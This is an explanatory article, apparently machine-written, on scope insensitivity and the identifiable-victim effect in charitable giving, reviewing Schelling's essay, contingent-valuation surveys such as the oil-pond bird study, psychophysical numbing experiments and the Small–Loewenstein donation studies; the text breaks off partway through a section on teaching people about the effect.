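# Scope insensitivity and the identifiable-victim effect in models of human giving

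## What it would mean for help to keep pace with need

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value or give hardly more when a problem affects many people (or animals) than when it affects a few. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to one identified person than to unidentified people with the same need. Economists and psychologists have looked for both in surveys, laboratory experiments and charities' donation records, and researchers have recently begun to run similar tests on language models. The evidence is stronger for scope insensitivity, which appears under many methods. The two best-known experiments on identified victims failed to replicate in large preregistered studies, in which researchers fixed their plan before collecting any data.

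### Schelling's distinction

Writers on the subject usually start from "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay by the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with a passage from it. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. People send so much small change for her that it swamps the post office. He then imagined a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more people will die of preventable causes. In that case, he wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

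Governments pay for safer roads and cleaner air, and Schelling wanted a way to work out what the added safety is worth. According to Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, Schelling asked what it is worth to lower the probability of death and declined to price the life of any known person. He proposed asking the people who might die. In Banzhaf's example, a cut in air pollution lowers the risk of early death by one in 500,000 for each resident of a city of one million. This saves two statistical lives, meaning that it prevents two deaths on average, though nobody can say whose. If each resident would pay $10 for the cleaner air, the whole city would pay $10 million, or $5 million per statistical life.

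Schelling did not see the gap between the girl and the hospitals as simply a mistake. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economist Robert Frank gives the standard example of a community that spends millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuses to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. According to Frank, Schelling insisted that this is not economically irrational, because the community is buying two different things. Accepting a tiny risk on the road is different from abandoning a known person in distress. Philosophers still disagree about whether that difference justifies the spending.

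Real cases differ in several ways at once. In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours down a well, and her family received over $700,000 in donations in the months after her rescue. Jenni and Loewenstein pointed out that a child in a well differs from a child whom better preventive care would have saved in at least four respects. The public has seen her picture and her parents. She will certainly die without help, while the other child only might. Her danger has already arrived. She is also the only person at risk, so rescuing her saves the whole group. We therefore can't tell from the size of the donations which of these differences led people to give.

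### Four comparisons

Experiments try to change one thing at a time. Four comparisons matter for everything that follows, and writers on charity often run them together.

| Comparison | What changes | What should stay fixed | What a donor who cares only about results would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified or unidentified | Whether it is settled, or known, who will get the help | Need, number of people, cost of helping | Give the same |
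| One or several | The size of the group in the appeal | Need of each person | Give more only if the gift helps more people |
| Few or many in need | How many people suffer from the problem | How many the gift would help | Give the same |
| Few or many helped | How many people the gift or programme would help | Need of each person, cost to the donor | Give more |

A name, a photograph and a life story identify a child, but they also give a donor reasons to like her, and the donor may be responding to those. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) removed these details by adapting the dictator game, a laboratory exercise in which one player decides how much money to hand to another. Some participants lost their money, and those who had kept theirs could give part of it to a loser, identified only by a number. In one version the draw for the recipient had already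 happened, and in the other it was about to happen. Participants gave more when the recipient had already been drawn, although they learned nothing about that person. This isolates identification about as well as any test could, whereas a charity's poster combines a face, a story and a single victim.

Whether a donor who cares about results should favour an appeal for eight sick children over an appeal for one depends on the cost per child. If $300,000 would treat either one child or all eight, a gift to the larger group does eight times as much good per dollar, and the donor should prefer it. If each child's treatment costs $300,000, a gift of $20 does the same good in either appeal, and the donor has no reason to favour the larger group. A report of the singularity effect, in which people give more to one child than to eight, therefore means something different in each case.

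The two quantities most often confused are the number of people in need and the number a gift helps. If $10 feeds one hungry child for a month, it does so whether ten children are hungry or ten million. Someone who cares only about what the gift achieves therefore has no reason to give more when ten million are hungry. Economists can derive this conclusion formally from what the next dollar buys. But if two safety programmes cost the donor the same, and one saves 2,000 lives while the other saves 200,000, the donor has reason to pay more for the larger one because choosing it saves an extra 198,000 people.

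The number of people in need limits how much money can do any good. If $10 feeds one child and ten children are hungry, an eleventh $10 feeds nobody. This limit matters to governments and large foundations but hardly ever to a person with $10. A high number may also be a sign that the problem is severe or that other donors have neglected it. But "number helped" has to mean the number of people whose help depends on the decision being made. A charity that reaches 200,000 people because it has a hundred times its neighbour's budget does no more than its neighbour with a given $10. And a person who would give a tenth of their income to the smaller of two programmes cannot give a hundred times as much to the larger, so even someone who cares a great deal about numbers will fall short of strict proportion when the sums are large.

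People's answers often follow neither number. They follow the ratio between them. Jenni and Loewenstein described two road-safety programmes, each of which would save exactly 25 lives a year. One would save 25 of the roughly 50,000 people who then died on American roads annually. The other would save all 25 of those who died at a particular highway interchange. Of 86 people who rated the programmes on a scale of importance, 44 put the interchange higher, 13 put the national programme higher and 29 rated them equally. The number helped was identical, so the preference cannot come from there. (The scenarios also differ in that one names a place where drivers die and the other describes a whole country, which may account for part of the gap.)

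Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, mention the other side of this preference, known as the "drop-in-the-bucket" effect, in which the same help seems more futile as the group in need grows. The ratio also complicates comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. If a plane crashes and kills all 120 passengers, the victims are 120 out of 120, but the day before, they were 120 predicted deaths among the millions who fly. A named child in an appeal is likewise one out of one. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, accepted that this alone could explain great generosity towards identified victims. They argued that identification also has its own effect, because the dictator-game result appeared when group size was held constant.

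Reviews of the research have to keep the variables apart for the same reason. In the meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) *Helping one or helping many?*, Butts and colleagues (2019) separated the size of the victim group from the total number of victims of the calamity. In an appeal for two children from a famine that threatens millions, the group size is two and the total is in the millions.

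### Slow, flat and falling

Suppose a woman gives $10 when her gift will go to one person, and researchers then ask what she would give if the same effort could help ten. If her giving rose in strict proportion to the need, she would offer $100. She might offer $25, which is an increase but much too small to keep pace. She might offer $10 again, so that the number of people makes no difference, or $6, so that she gives less to help ten people than to help one.

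The $25 and $10 gifts are examples of scope insensitivity. The $6 gift is an example of compassion fade, a stronger claim that needs stronger evidence because total help must fall when more people stand to gain. Reporting help per person can obscure this distinction. Her gift drops from $10 to $2.50, $1 or 60 cents per person, so all three patterns look like compassion fade. A fourth finding, psychophysical numbing, is that people value saving the same number of lives less when more lives are at risk. The two road-safety programmes are set up this way.

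The meaning of a flat line also depends on what the horizontal axis shows. If it shows the number of people helped, a flat line is the puzzling result called scope insensitivity. If it shows the number in need, and the effect of each gift is fixed, a donor who cares only about results would produce a flat line, and a falling line would be the puzzling result. A report that people "give no more to millions than to thousands" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which number the experimenter varied.

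### How researchers put the question

In separate evaluation a person judges one appeal on its own, while in joint evaluation the same person sees two or more side by side. The choice matters a good deal for how people judge numbers, because few people know whether 2,000 lives is a lot for a safety programme to save until they see another programme that saves 200,000. Most appeals reach donors one at a time, so separate evaluation is closer to ordinary giving. Joint evaluation is closer to how a foundation compares many applications.

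Jenni and Loewenstein tested which preferences people would stand by when they compared scenarios directly. They had 86 people rate the scenarios separately and 41 others compare them, with "equally important" as a permitted answer. The preference for saving 25 out of 25 held up in direct comparison, where 21 people chose it, 3 chose the national programme and 17 called them equal. The preference for preventing certain deaths did not hold up. One scenario described contaminated yogurt that would certainly kill ten of about a thousand buyers. In the other, each buyer had a one per cent chance of dying, so ten deaths were only the best estimate. In separate ratings, 26 people gave the certain deaths more weight and 6 gave them less, but in direct comparison the split was 11 to 8. Jenni and Loewenstein reasoned that a preference which appears only in separate ratings operates without people's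 awareness or intention. That is plausible, but a split of 11 to 8 is weak evidence for it. The ratings were also only loosely separate, because each person saw every scenario at some point in the questionnaire. A stricter design gives each version to different people and compares the group averages.

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, added forced choice, in which participants must pick one project. Across ten studies with 9,187 participants, he tested seven effects, including the identifiable-victim effect, in all three formats. He also separated a weak form of each effect, where the two projects are equally efficient, from a strong form, where they are not. A preference for identified victims does harm when it leads people to help fewer patients, but not when it only breaks ties.

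Studies also differ in what they count as help. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants marked a scale from one to five and gave no money. Many surveys ask what people would pay but don't require them to pay it. In other experiments, participants receive a few dollars and can donate some of it, so the gift is real, but it comes from a windfall. All of these measures can have a ceiling. Someone with $5 to give away who offers $3 for one child cannot offer $24 for eight, and someone who has already marked five on the scale cannot go higher. Such studies can show whether help rises, stays level or falls as need grows, but not whether it stays in proportion to need.

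### Reading the size of an effect

Studies report their results in a few standard units, which can be explained with one invented experiment. Each person in two groups receives $5 and may donate any part of it. Those who read about a named child give $2.60 on average, and those who read about an unnamed child give $2.40. Within each group, the standard deviation of the gifts (roughly, their typical distance from the average) is $2.

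Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Here that is 20 cents divided by $2, or 0.1. The correlation r measures how closely the size of the gift tracks the group a person was in, from 0 for no relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. With two equal groups and a small effect, r is about half of d, here 0.05. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in gifts that goes with one factor, after setting aside whatever the experiment's other factors explain. With only one factor it equals r squared, here 0.0025. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, a small effect is a d of 0.2, an r of 0.1 or an eta squared of 0.01, so this effect falls below the threshold for small. If the gifts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the named-child group would give more than one from the other group about 53 times in 100. But 8% more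 money is still worth having for a charity that sends out a million letters.

None of these units measures proportion. Suppose people offer $50 to save 2,000 lives and $60 to save 200,000, with a standard deviation of $50. Then d is 0.2, and the rise will be statistically significant in a large enough survey, even though the offer has grown by only a fifth while the number of lives has grown a hundredfold. The ratio of the two offers is more useful for questions of scope.

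Detecting small effects also requires large samples. An experimenter needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.1 at the usual 5% threshold. With 60 people in each group, the observed d must reach about 0.36 to be significant. If the true d is 0.1, any significant result in the right direction from a study of that size is at least three times too large.

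## Surveys on what people would pay to save more lives

Much of the evidence on scope insensitivity comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes it as a way to estimate what a public good is worth to people simply because it exists. For example, a person in Ohio may be willing to pay to keep sea otters in Alaska alive, even if they never see one.

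The method became a legal issue in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska and lawyers had to argue over the monetary value of the damage. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (2010) write in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* that only two nationally prominent studies had put a value on cleaner water by then, and neither dealt with a large oil spill at sea. In this book, a reprint of a 1992 monograph, they tested the method's accuracy with their own surveys, one of which became the best-known example of scope insensitivity.

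### Birds in oil ponds

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds, which they mistake for water. Each of three groups read a different number of yearly deaths (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and was told that nets over the ponds would prevent them. Asked how much they would pay for the nets, respondents gave average answers of $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by a tenth. If offers grow as a power of the number of birds, the exponent is about 0.02, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean that offers rise in proportion to the number of birds.

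These figures are means, and people could name any sum, so a few very large offers can move them. Kahneman and colleagues give no sample sizes or measure of spread with them, and the dip from $80 to $78 is no evidence of compassion fade. Strict proportion would have required an average of $8,000 for the largest number. Few people could pay that much, but the average could have risen well above $88 without coming near it.

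Other surveys that varied the quantity of one kind of good gave similar results, though willingness to pay usually varied more with quantity. Kahneman and colleagues collected the following examples.

| What researchers varied | Quantity multiplied by | Average stated payment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.1 |
| Wilderness areas protected in four western US states | 57 | 1.28 |
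| Non-fatal road injuries prevented in the UK | 3 | 1.29 |
| Risk of death from chlorinated drinking water | about 600 | about 4 |
| Lives saved, in a laboratory experiment | 10 | no effect |

The road-injury result is less extreme than it looks. If payments kept rising by 29% with each tripling, a hundredfold increase would nearly triple them, whereas the offers for birds barely changed. The bird survey is therefore at the low end of the range and a poor guide to how much people usually respond. In all the surveys, though, payments rose much more slowly than quantities.

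### An image of one bird, or a purchase of satisfaction

Kahneman and colleagues explain these results by what they call judgment by prototype. A respondent reads about the oil ponds and pictures a typical incident, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in black oil. The feeling this picture arouses determines how much the respondent offers to pay. People offer roughly the same amount to save 2,000 birds from drowning as to save 200,000 because they picture the same thing in both cases.

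Psychologists have found the same neglect of size in tasks that have nothing to do with charity. People judge a past painful medical procedure by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. When they draw conclusions from a sample, they mostly consider whether the result resembles the population and give little weight to the sample's size. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neglect of size in a survey on birds follows the same general rule, and that better wording will not remove it.

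Their account does allow numbers to have some effect when people notice them and can tell whether they are high or low. In unpublished work that they describe, Kahneman and Ritov told respondents that an animal population on a coastal preserve had declined by some percentage. They varied the species and the size of the decline, and some respondents said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to that species. A worse decline increased this amount by roughly the same number of dollars for every species. Suppose people would divert $10 to dolphins and $4 to a less popular animal after a mild decline. If they multiplied their concern by the severity of the problem, a decline bad enough to raise the amount for dolphins to $20 would raise the amount for the other animal to $8. If they added, both amounts might rise by $5, to $15 and $9. The results followed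 the additive pattern almost perfectly, which suggests that people treat size as one more feature of the problem instead of multiplying their concern by it.

A few years earlier, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had offered a different explanation. They wrote in a 1992 article that survey answers reflect "willingness to pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to public goods" (quoted in Carson (1997), *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*). On this view, respondents are paying for a good feeling, which economists call warm glow. They would pay eighty dollars to feel they had done their part, and not much more for that feeling if the flock were larger.

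Both accounts predict that payments won't rise with the number of birds saved, so the bird survey can't decide between them. Under one, respondents are pricing the plight of a single bird, and under the other, their own satisfaction at having helped. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, collected some evidence on this by showing 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum short headlines about public problems, each with a proposed remedy. Some visitors said what they would pay, while others rated the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, their political support for the remedy or the importance of the problem. When Kahneman and Ritov ranked the 37 problems by each measure, the ranking by payment correlated at 0.84 with both the ranking by expected satisfaction and the ranking by political support. The correlation with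 satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that people are buying moral satisfaction, since political support involves no purchase and correlated with payment just as strongly. An underlying like or dislike that shaped every answer explains both correlations.

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, tested the satisfaction account more directly. Their 11 experiments generally gave evidence against warm glow, as well as against the ideas that people treat the question as a request for a contribution or keep a fixed budget for each kind of good. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, in which people judge mainly by the feature that stands out. This is closer to judgment by prototype, since in both cases people attend to the kind of problem rather than its size.

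Many economists dismissed this argument. Carson objects that motives do not matter so long as the person would really pay. He quotes the economist Glenn Harrison, who replied to Kahneman and Knetsch, "I call my utility 'jolly'", and said that what others call theirs is their own business. But if this defence is right and the bird figures are genuine economic values, the public values the additional 198,000 birds at only $8 per person. Kahneman and colleagues point out that it would be good news for polluters if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes.

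### Carson's defence of the surveys

Both sides of the dispute had financial backing. Carson notes that Exxon sponsored a collection of research critical of contingent valuation, and that Kahneman and Desvousges were among those who testified for oil and chemical companies before a government panel. Carson had worked on a survey of the Exxon Valdez damage with support from the State of Alaska.

He accepted that surveys can produce insensitivity to scope, but claimed that researchers can usually avoid it by describing the good clearly, testing the questionnaire beforehand and running the survey well. A vague description may lead respondents to value something larger or smaller than the researcher intended, or to treat a single lake as a symbol of the whole environment. Respondents may also doubt that the government will deliver the programme, and a person who expects nothing from either version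 has no reason to pay more for the larger one.

Carson gives an example of a subtler way a survey can fail. Five endangered species share a habitat, and researchers tell one group that buying the land will protect all five and another group that it will protect two. People in the second group may realize that the purchase will protect the other three as well. If both groups then offer $30, they are offering the same amount for what they believe is the same result. The bird survey may have a similar flaw, since every group was asked to pay for nets over oil ponds, and some respondents may have based their offers on the nets rather than the number of birds saved.

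Carson also re-examined the claim that started the argument, Kahneman's report in the 1980s that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to save the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to save those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Textbooks repeated this as a fact, but Kahneman had published a graph and no statistical test. Carson read approximate values off the graph and found that people would pay 50% more for the whole province. He is right that this is more than "slightly", but it is still a small increase for so many more lakes.

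Critics had said that few scope tests with independent samples existed apart from those by Kahneman and by researchers paid by Exxon. Carson found more than 30. According to a later tally, his review includes 22 studies that investigated scope. Four found no response to scope, two gave mixed results, and the other 16 passed, so it is wrong to say that respondents to such surveys generally ignore quantity.

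Passing a scope test means less than it seems to, however, because the usual test requires only that people offer significantly more for the larger good. A very small increase can pass in a large enough sample. Some passes are also hard to interpret. Carson and others (1994) surveyed Californians about the harm that the pesticide DDT had done to wildlife around Los Angeles Harbor. People offered more when the description covered two fish (the white croaker and the kelp bass) and two birds (the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon) than when it covered the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues object that people may care more about eagles than about croakers. They suspect that respondents price such a list by its most valuable item, in which case adding an eagle raises the offer but adding a third fish would not.

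Whitehead, Haab and Huang (1998) write in *Part-whole bias in contingent valuation* that earlier results suggest questionnaire design and the type of good matter more than whether researchers save money by using the telephone or the post. So we can't blame all the failures on cheap surveys, though some defenders of the method did.

### How much more is enough

In 1993 a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) on whether to trust contingent valuation. The panel wrote that it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". This left open what counted as inadequate, and economists were still debating the question more than twenty years later. Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria for adequacy in 2012, and *On the adequacy of scope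 test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) criticized their proposal.

The economist Peter Diamond proposed the strictest standard, the adding-up test. People who would pay no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000 can still have consistent preferences, because they might be indifferent to any birds beyond the first 2,000. To check this, researchers tell a separate group that the first 2,000 birds are already safe and ask what they would pay to save the other 198,000. Someone who would pay $80 for the first 2,000 and $88 for all 200,000 should offer about $8 for the rest, apart from a small correction for the money already spent. If people offer $80 again, they are pricing whatever the survey presents to them. Kahneman and colleagues would be very surprised if survey answers reliably passed. Carson objects that the test depends on strong additional assumptions, which he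 thinks are unlikely to hold for the goods such surveys usually value.

The amount people say they would pay also depends on the order of the questions. In one study cited by Kahneman and colleagues, people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when researchers asked about it alone. Others first named a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, and they gave the coast 29 cents. Carson replies that economic theory predicts lower offers for goods that come later in a sequence, because the person has already spent money and gained other goods. That explains why the offer fell, but it is harder to believe that it explains a fall by a factor of nearly 300.

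More recent work has moved beyond judging surveys as pass or fail. Dugstad, Grimsrud and Kipperberg (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, distinguish a statistically significant response to scope from one large enough to matter economically. Scope elasticity is roughly the percentage by which payment rises when the quantity rises by one per cent. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in the Arctic. Their basic analysis gave ambiguous results on scope, and they concluded that failing a statistical test does not by itself make a survey invalid. This is reasonable, since a noisy survey can miss a real response. But it also makes scope tests less useful as a check, because a survey that fails one may still be considered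 valid.

### When more people are at risk

All these surveys change how much good a programme does. Studies of psychophysical numbing change only how many people are in danger.

The term "psychophysical numbing" comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and none in a bright one. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) proposed that people perceive deaths in the same way. They drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decision-making, in which each additional loss matters less than the one before. If the first deaths in a disaster weigh most, then cutting the toll from 2,000 to 1,000 will seem a greater achievement than cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000. Slovic still held this view in *Valuing life* (2024), where he writes that people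 vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but that the same life loses its value when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

In the first of their experiments, 54 economics students imagined being officials in a small developing country, considering four programmes. Two would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. Participants compared each refugee programme with a transport programme and an employment programme at home, but never with the other refugee programme. On a scale from −6 to 6, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. At the end, the researchers asked directly where it was better to save lives. About 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger.

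Only one participant mentioned that a limited supply of water might start a riot among 250,000 thirsty people, and only seven mentioned that the survivors might catch cholera again. Both could be good reasons to prefer the smaller camp, but some of the seven gave reinfection as a reason to help the larger one.

In the second experiment, 162 students rated a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet a further 45% of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 and a further 2% in a camp of 250,000. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and said they would send the plane 93% of the time to small camps and 59% of the time to large ones. These figures exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

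Part of the gap in ratings may come from the wording. The question asked about the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp", and meeting nearly half of a camp's need changes that camp far more than meeting 2% does. A student could therefore rate the benefit higher while believing that the lives are equally valuable. The wording explains the gap in decisions less easily, because the students also said whether the plane was worth sending.

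Researchers call the preference for saving a larger share of those at risk proportion dominance. Jenni and Loewenstein also found it in their road-safety scenarios and concluded that it was the most important reason why people treat identified and statistical lives differently. Proportion dominance and numbing make the same prediction for the two camps, but the plane experiment gives some evidence to distinguish them. In some scenarios, other countries were already meeting most of the need, and the plane would raise the share met in a large camp from 93% to 95%. In others, it would raise the share from 5% to 7%. Students rated the benefit higher when most of the need was already met (5.73 against 5.27, averaged over both sizes of camp), although the plane added 2 percentage points either way. A simple preference for large shares doesn't predict this difference, but numbing does, because the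 last remaining deaths weigh most. However, the difference vanished when students decided whether to send the plane. They sent it 77% of the time when other aid was plentiful and 75% when it was scarce.

In a third experiment, another 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. They did this for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students demanded more lives saved for the larger diseases, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. The 28% who set the same number for all three diseases required far fewer, with a median of only 100.

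The same students then ranked three proposals with the expected results given: 10,000 lives saved out of 15,000, 15,000 out of 160,000, and 20,000 out of 290,000. Once they could compare all three side by side, more than 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved and only about 16% by the proportion, even though the students had just required ten times as many lives saved for a larger disease.

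Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated both times. The original partial eta squared was 0.55, and the replications gave 0.62 and 0.24, all very large by the usual standards. The experiment with the four government programmes did not replicate in any of three attempts. Unexpectedly, participants preferred to save 4,500 people in the larger camp, with effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 in the original. Ziano and colleagues call this sensitization.

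With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain three reversals in a row. Ziano and colleagues discuss possible causes that include how people compared the programmes, what they knew and whether they put their own country first. It may matter that the plane experiment stated how much of the need each plane would meet, while the other experiment gave two raw numbers and left people to work out the proportion. People who read only "250,000 refugees" may assume the emergency is graver and see help as more urgent, until they are told how little of the need it will meet. That explanation is a guess, but the results do show that people have no fixed tendency to value a life less because many others are in danger.

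### Asking one person about several numbers

The bird survey gave each group a single number, so its averages reveal little about any individual. Suppose the average offer doubles when the number of lives rises tenfold. Everyone may have doubled their offer, or one person in nine may have multiplied it by ten while the other eight kept theirs the same. A charity or government would want to know which happened, and can only find out from a within-person design, in which the same people answer for several numbers.

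A US experiment asked 600 participants about government regulations that would prolong lives. Some participants said what national cost they would accept for a rule that prolonged 10, 100 or 1,000 lives. Others said how many lives a rule would have to prolong if it cost the country $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. When the given number changed tenfold, the answers generally changed by less than tenfold. In some subgroups the answers changed in strict proportion, and in others they changed by more. Starting with the smallest or the largest number made no difference.

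When researchers named the number of lives, the value per life fell as that number rose, but when they named the cost, the value per life rose with the cost. Both results can occur if people's answers increase less than proportionally with the number they are given. For example, a woman might accept a cost of $1 billion to prolong 100 lives and $5 billion to prolong 1,000, so her value per life falls from $10 million to $5 million. Asked instead how many lives would justify a given cost, she might require 100 lives for $1 billion and 500 for $10 billion, so her value per life rises from $10 million to $20 million. The lives-first version alone therefore doesn't show that people care less about each life when there are more of them, because the costs-first version would support the reverse.

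Within-person designs may overstate how much people respond to numbers when they see only one appeal. As in joint evaluation, participants can judge each number against the others, and Kahneman and colleagues argue that the variation also draws their attention to quantity. These experiments do show that people can respond to numbers when a comparison prompts them to. But comparison does not guarantee good answers, since the students who rated the water-purification plane saw both small and large camps and still favoured the small ones.

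### From stated payments to real ones

Respondents in the bird survey did not have to pay for the nets. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* reports that the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is sometimes very large and sometimes absent, and attributes much of this to the pleasure of seeing oneself as a good person. People can get that pleasure from a generous survey answer without paying anything. If it accounts for much of the $80, we learn little from the fact that the amount hardly grows with the number of birds.

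It is also unclear what respondents think their money would do. Researchers may intend the question as a vote on a whole programme, in which everyone pays and all 200,000 birds live. A respondent may instead think of her $80 as a donation that buys a few nets. Her donation would then help the same number of birds in every version of the question, so she is right to offer the same sum. To rule this out, the questionnaire has to state who will pay and what happens if they refuse, and respondents have to believe it.

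The amount people say they would pay also depends on the question that came before. Kahneman and colleagues asked about two problems, damage to coral reefs in Asia and a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who considered the cancer first said they would pay an average of $69 to deal with it, while those who considered the reefs first said they would pay $109 to deal with the cancer. Since a preceding question can raise an offer by more than half, the $8 difference between offers for the smallest and largest flocks of birds is very unreliable.

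Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence consists of verbal answers to hypothetical questions. They suspect that feelings govern many real economic decisions in much the same way, but they allow that a reader could accept their account of surveys and still believe people choose more carefully when their own money is at stake.

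## Experiments comparing a named victim with unnamed ones

Much of the early work on identified victims used real money. In the simplest test, a dictator game, Small and Loewenstein varied only whether givers drew their recipient before or after deciding how much to share.

### A recipient already chosen

The players were students at Carnegie Mellon University, who played in groups of ten and each started with $10 in tokens. Givers who had already drawn a recipient's number shared $3.42 on average, and those who had not yet drawn one shared $2.12, a statistically significant difference (Cohen's d of about 0.6, p = 0.02). About 46% of the first group gave at least $5, compared with 19% of the second. Similar proportions gave nothing (15% and 19%), so the draw affected how much people gave and not whether they gave.

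The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, but their test treats every student as a separate case. They report 76 students, which means about eight sessions if that number counts everyone who took part, or about fifteen if it counts only the givers. A few unusually generous sessions could therefore have produced much of the gap. Second, givers in the early-draw version had to complete the sentence "I am linked with number" before they decided. Writing that down may make people feel more connected to someone than just knowing the draw is over.

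Their second study avoids both problems. In it, 234 people at the airport, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh filled in a survey for $5 and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses with families in need. The letter described four families on the waiting list, including a single mother of four whose home had a leaking roof and birds in the attic. Half the letters said the charity had already decided which family needed the house most, and half said it would decide later. No participant learned which family it was. Staff handed out the letters in random order, without knowing there were two versions.

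People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the recipient and $2.33 when it had not (d of about 0.26). This time the wording also affected whether people gave at all, with 69.5% giving something when the recipient had been chosen and 56.9% when not. Both differences are right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). This study is better designed than the previous one, but its effect is smaller and its statistical evidence is weaker.

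People might give less to a charity that has not yet picked a family because it looks less organized. To check this, Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to 42 other students and asked how likely it was that the money would really go towards a house. The average ratings were 5.8 out of 7 for the family already chosen and 5.7 for the family not yet chosen, and the students thought the two families were about equally needy. A sample that small could have revealed only a large difference, but these averages don't suggest one. The students felt no more sympathy for the family already chosen, so the experiment gives no evidence that sympathy caused the larger gifts.

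### Rokia and the famine statistics

Charities usually show donors the face of someone in need, rather than saying only that they have chosen someone. *Sympathy and callousness*, the 2007 paper by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, describes four experiments with an appeal that shows a face. On and around a university campus in Pennsylvania, people answered an unrelated survey about technology and received five one-dollar bills, an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. They could seal any part of the $5 in the envelope, and the charity received the money they gave.

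One letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was desperately poor and faced severe hunger. The other gave facts about hunger in Africa: food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi, a 42% fall in Zambia's maize production, four million Angolans driven from their homes and more than 11 million Ethiopians in need of food. The table gives the average donation out of $5 in each experiment.

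| Experiment | What people read or did first | Famine statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (121 people) | Nothing | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| | Lesson on the identifiable-victim effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| Study 2 (99 people) | Lesson: people react more to specific victims | $1.12 | $1.00 |
| | Lesson: people react less to statistics | $1.43 | $1.37 |
| Study 3 (159 people) | Nothing | $1.14 | $2.38 |
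| | Nothing, but Rokia's letter included the statistics | | $1.43 |
| Study 4 (165 people) | Arithmetic problems | $1.54 | $1.19 |
| | Questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |

In the first and third studies, people who had read nothing beforehand gave at least twice as much to Rokia as to the causes in the statistics. This result made the experiments famous, but the letters differ in much more than identification. Rokia is one child, while the statistics are about millions of people, many of them adults. Her letter has a photograph, a statement that her life "will be changed for the better" by the gift, and a list of what the charity will do, including feeding her, educating her and providing basic medical care. The statistics describe a disaster but don't explain what $5 would do, although everyone had read that donations would help to relieve the food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia,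 neither of which includes Rokia's country, Mali. A donor who cares only about results could reasonably prefer the letter that explains what the money buys.

The comparison can therefore show reliably whether one kind of fundraising letter works better than another, but it is a poor test of whether people value an identified life more than an unidentified one.

### Teaching people about the effect

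Small, Loewenstein and Slovic wanted to know whether learning about the inconsistency would make people more generous to the millions or less generous to Rokia. In Study 1, half the participants first read a short lesson on how people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with the donations for Jessica McClure as an example.

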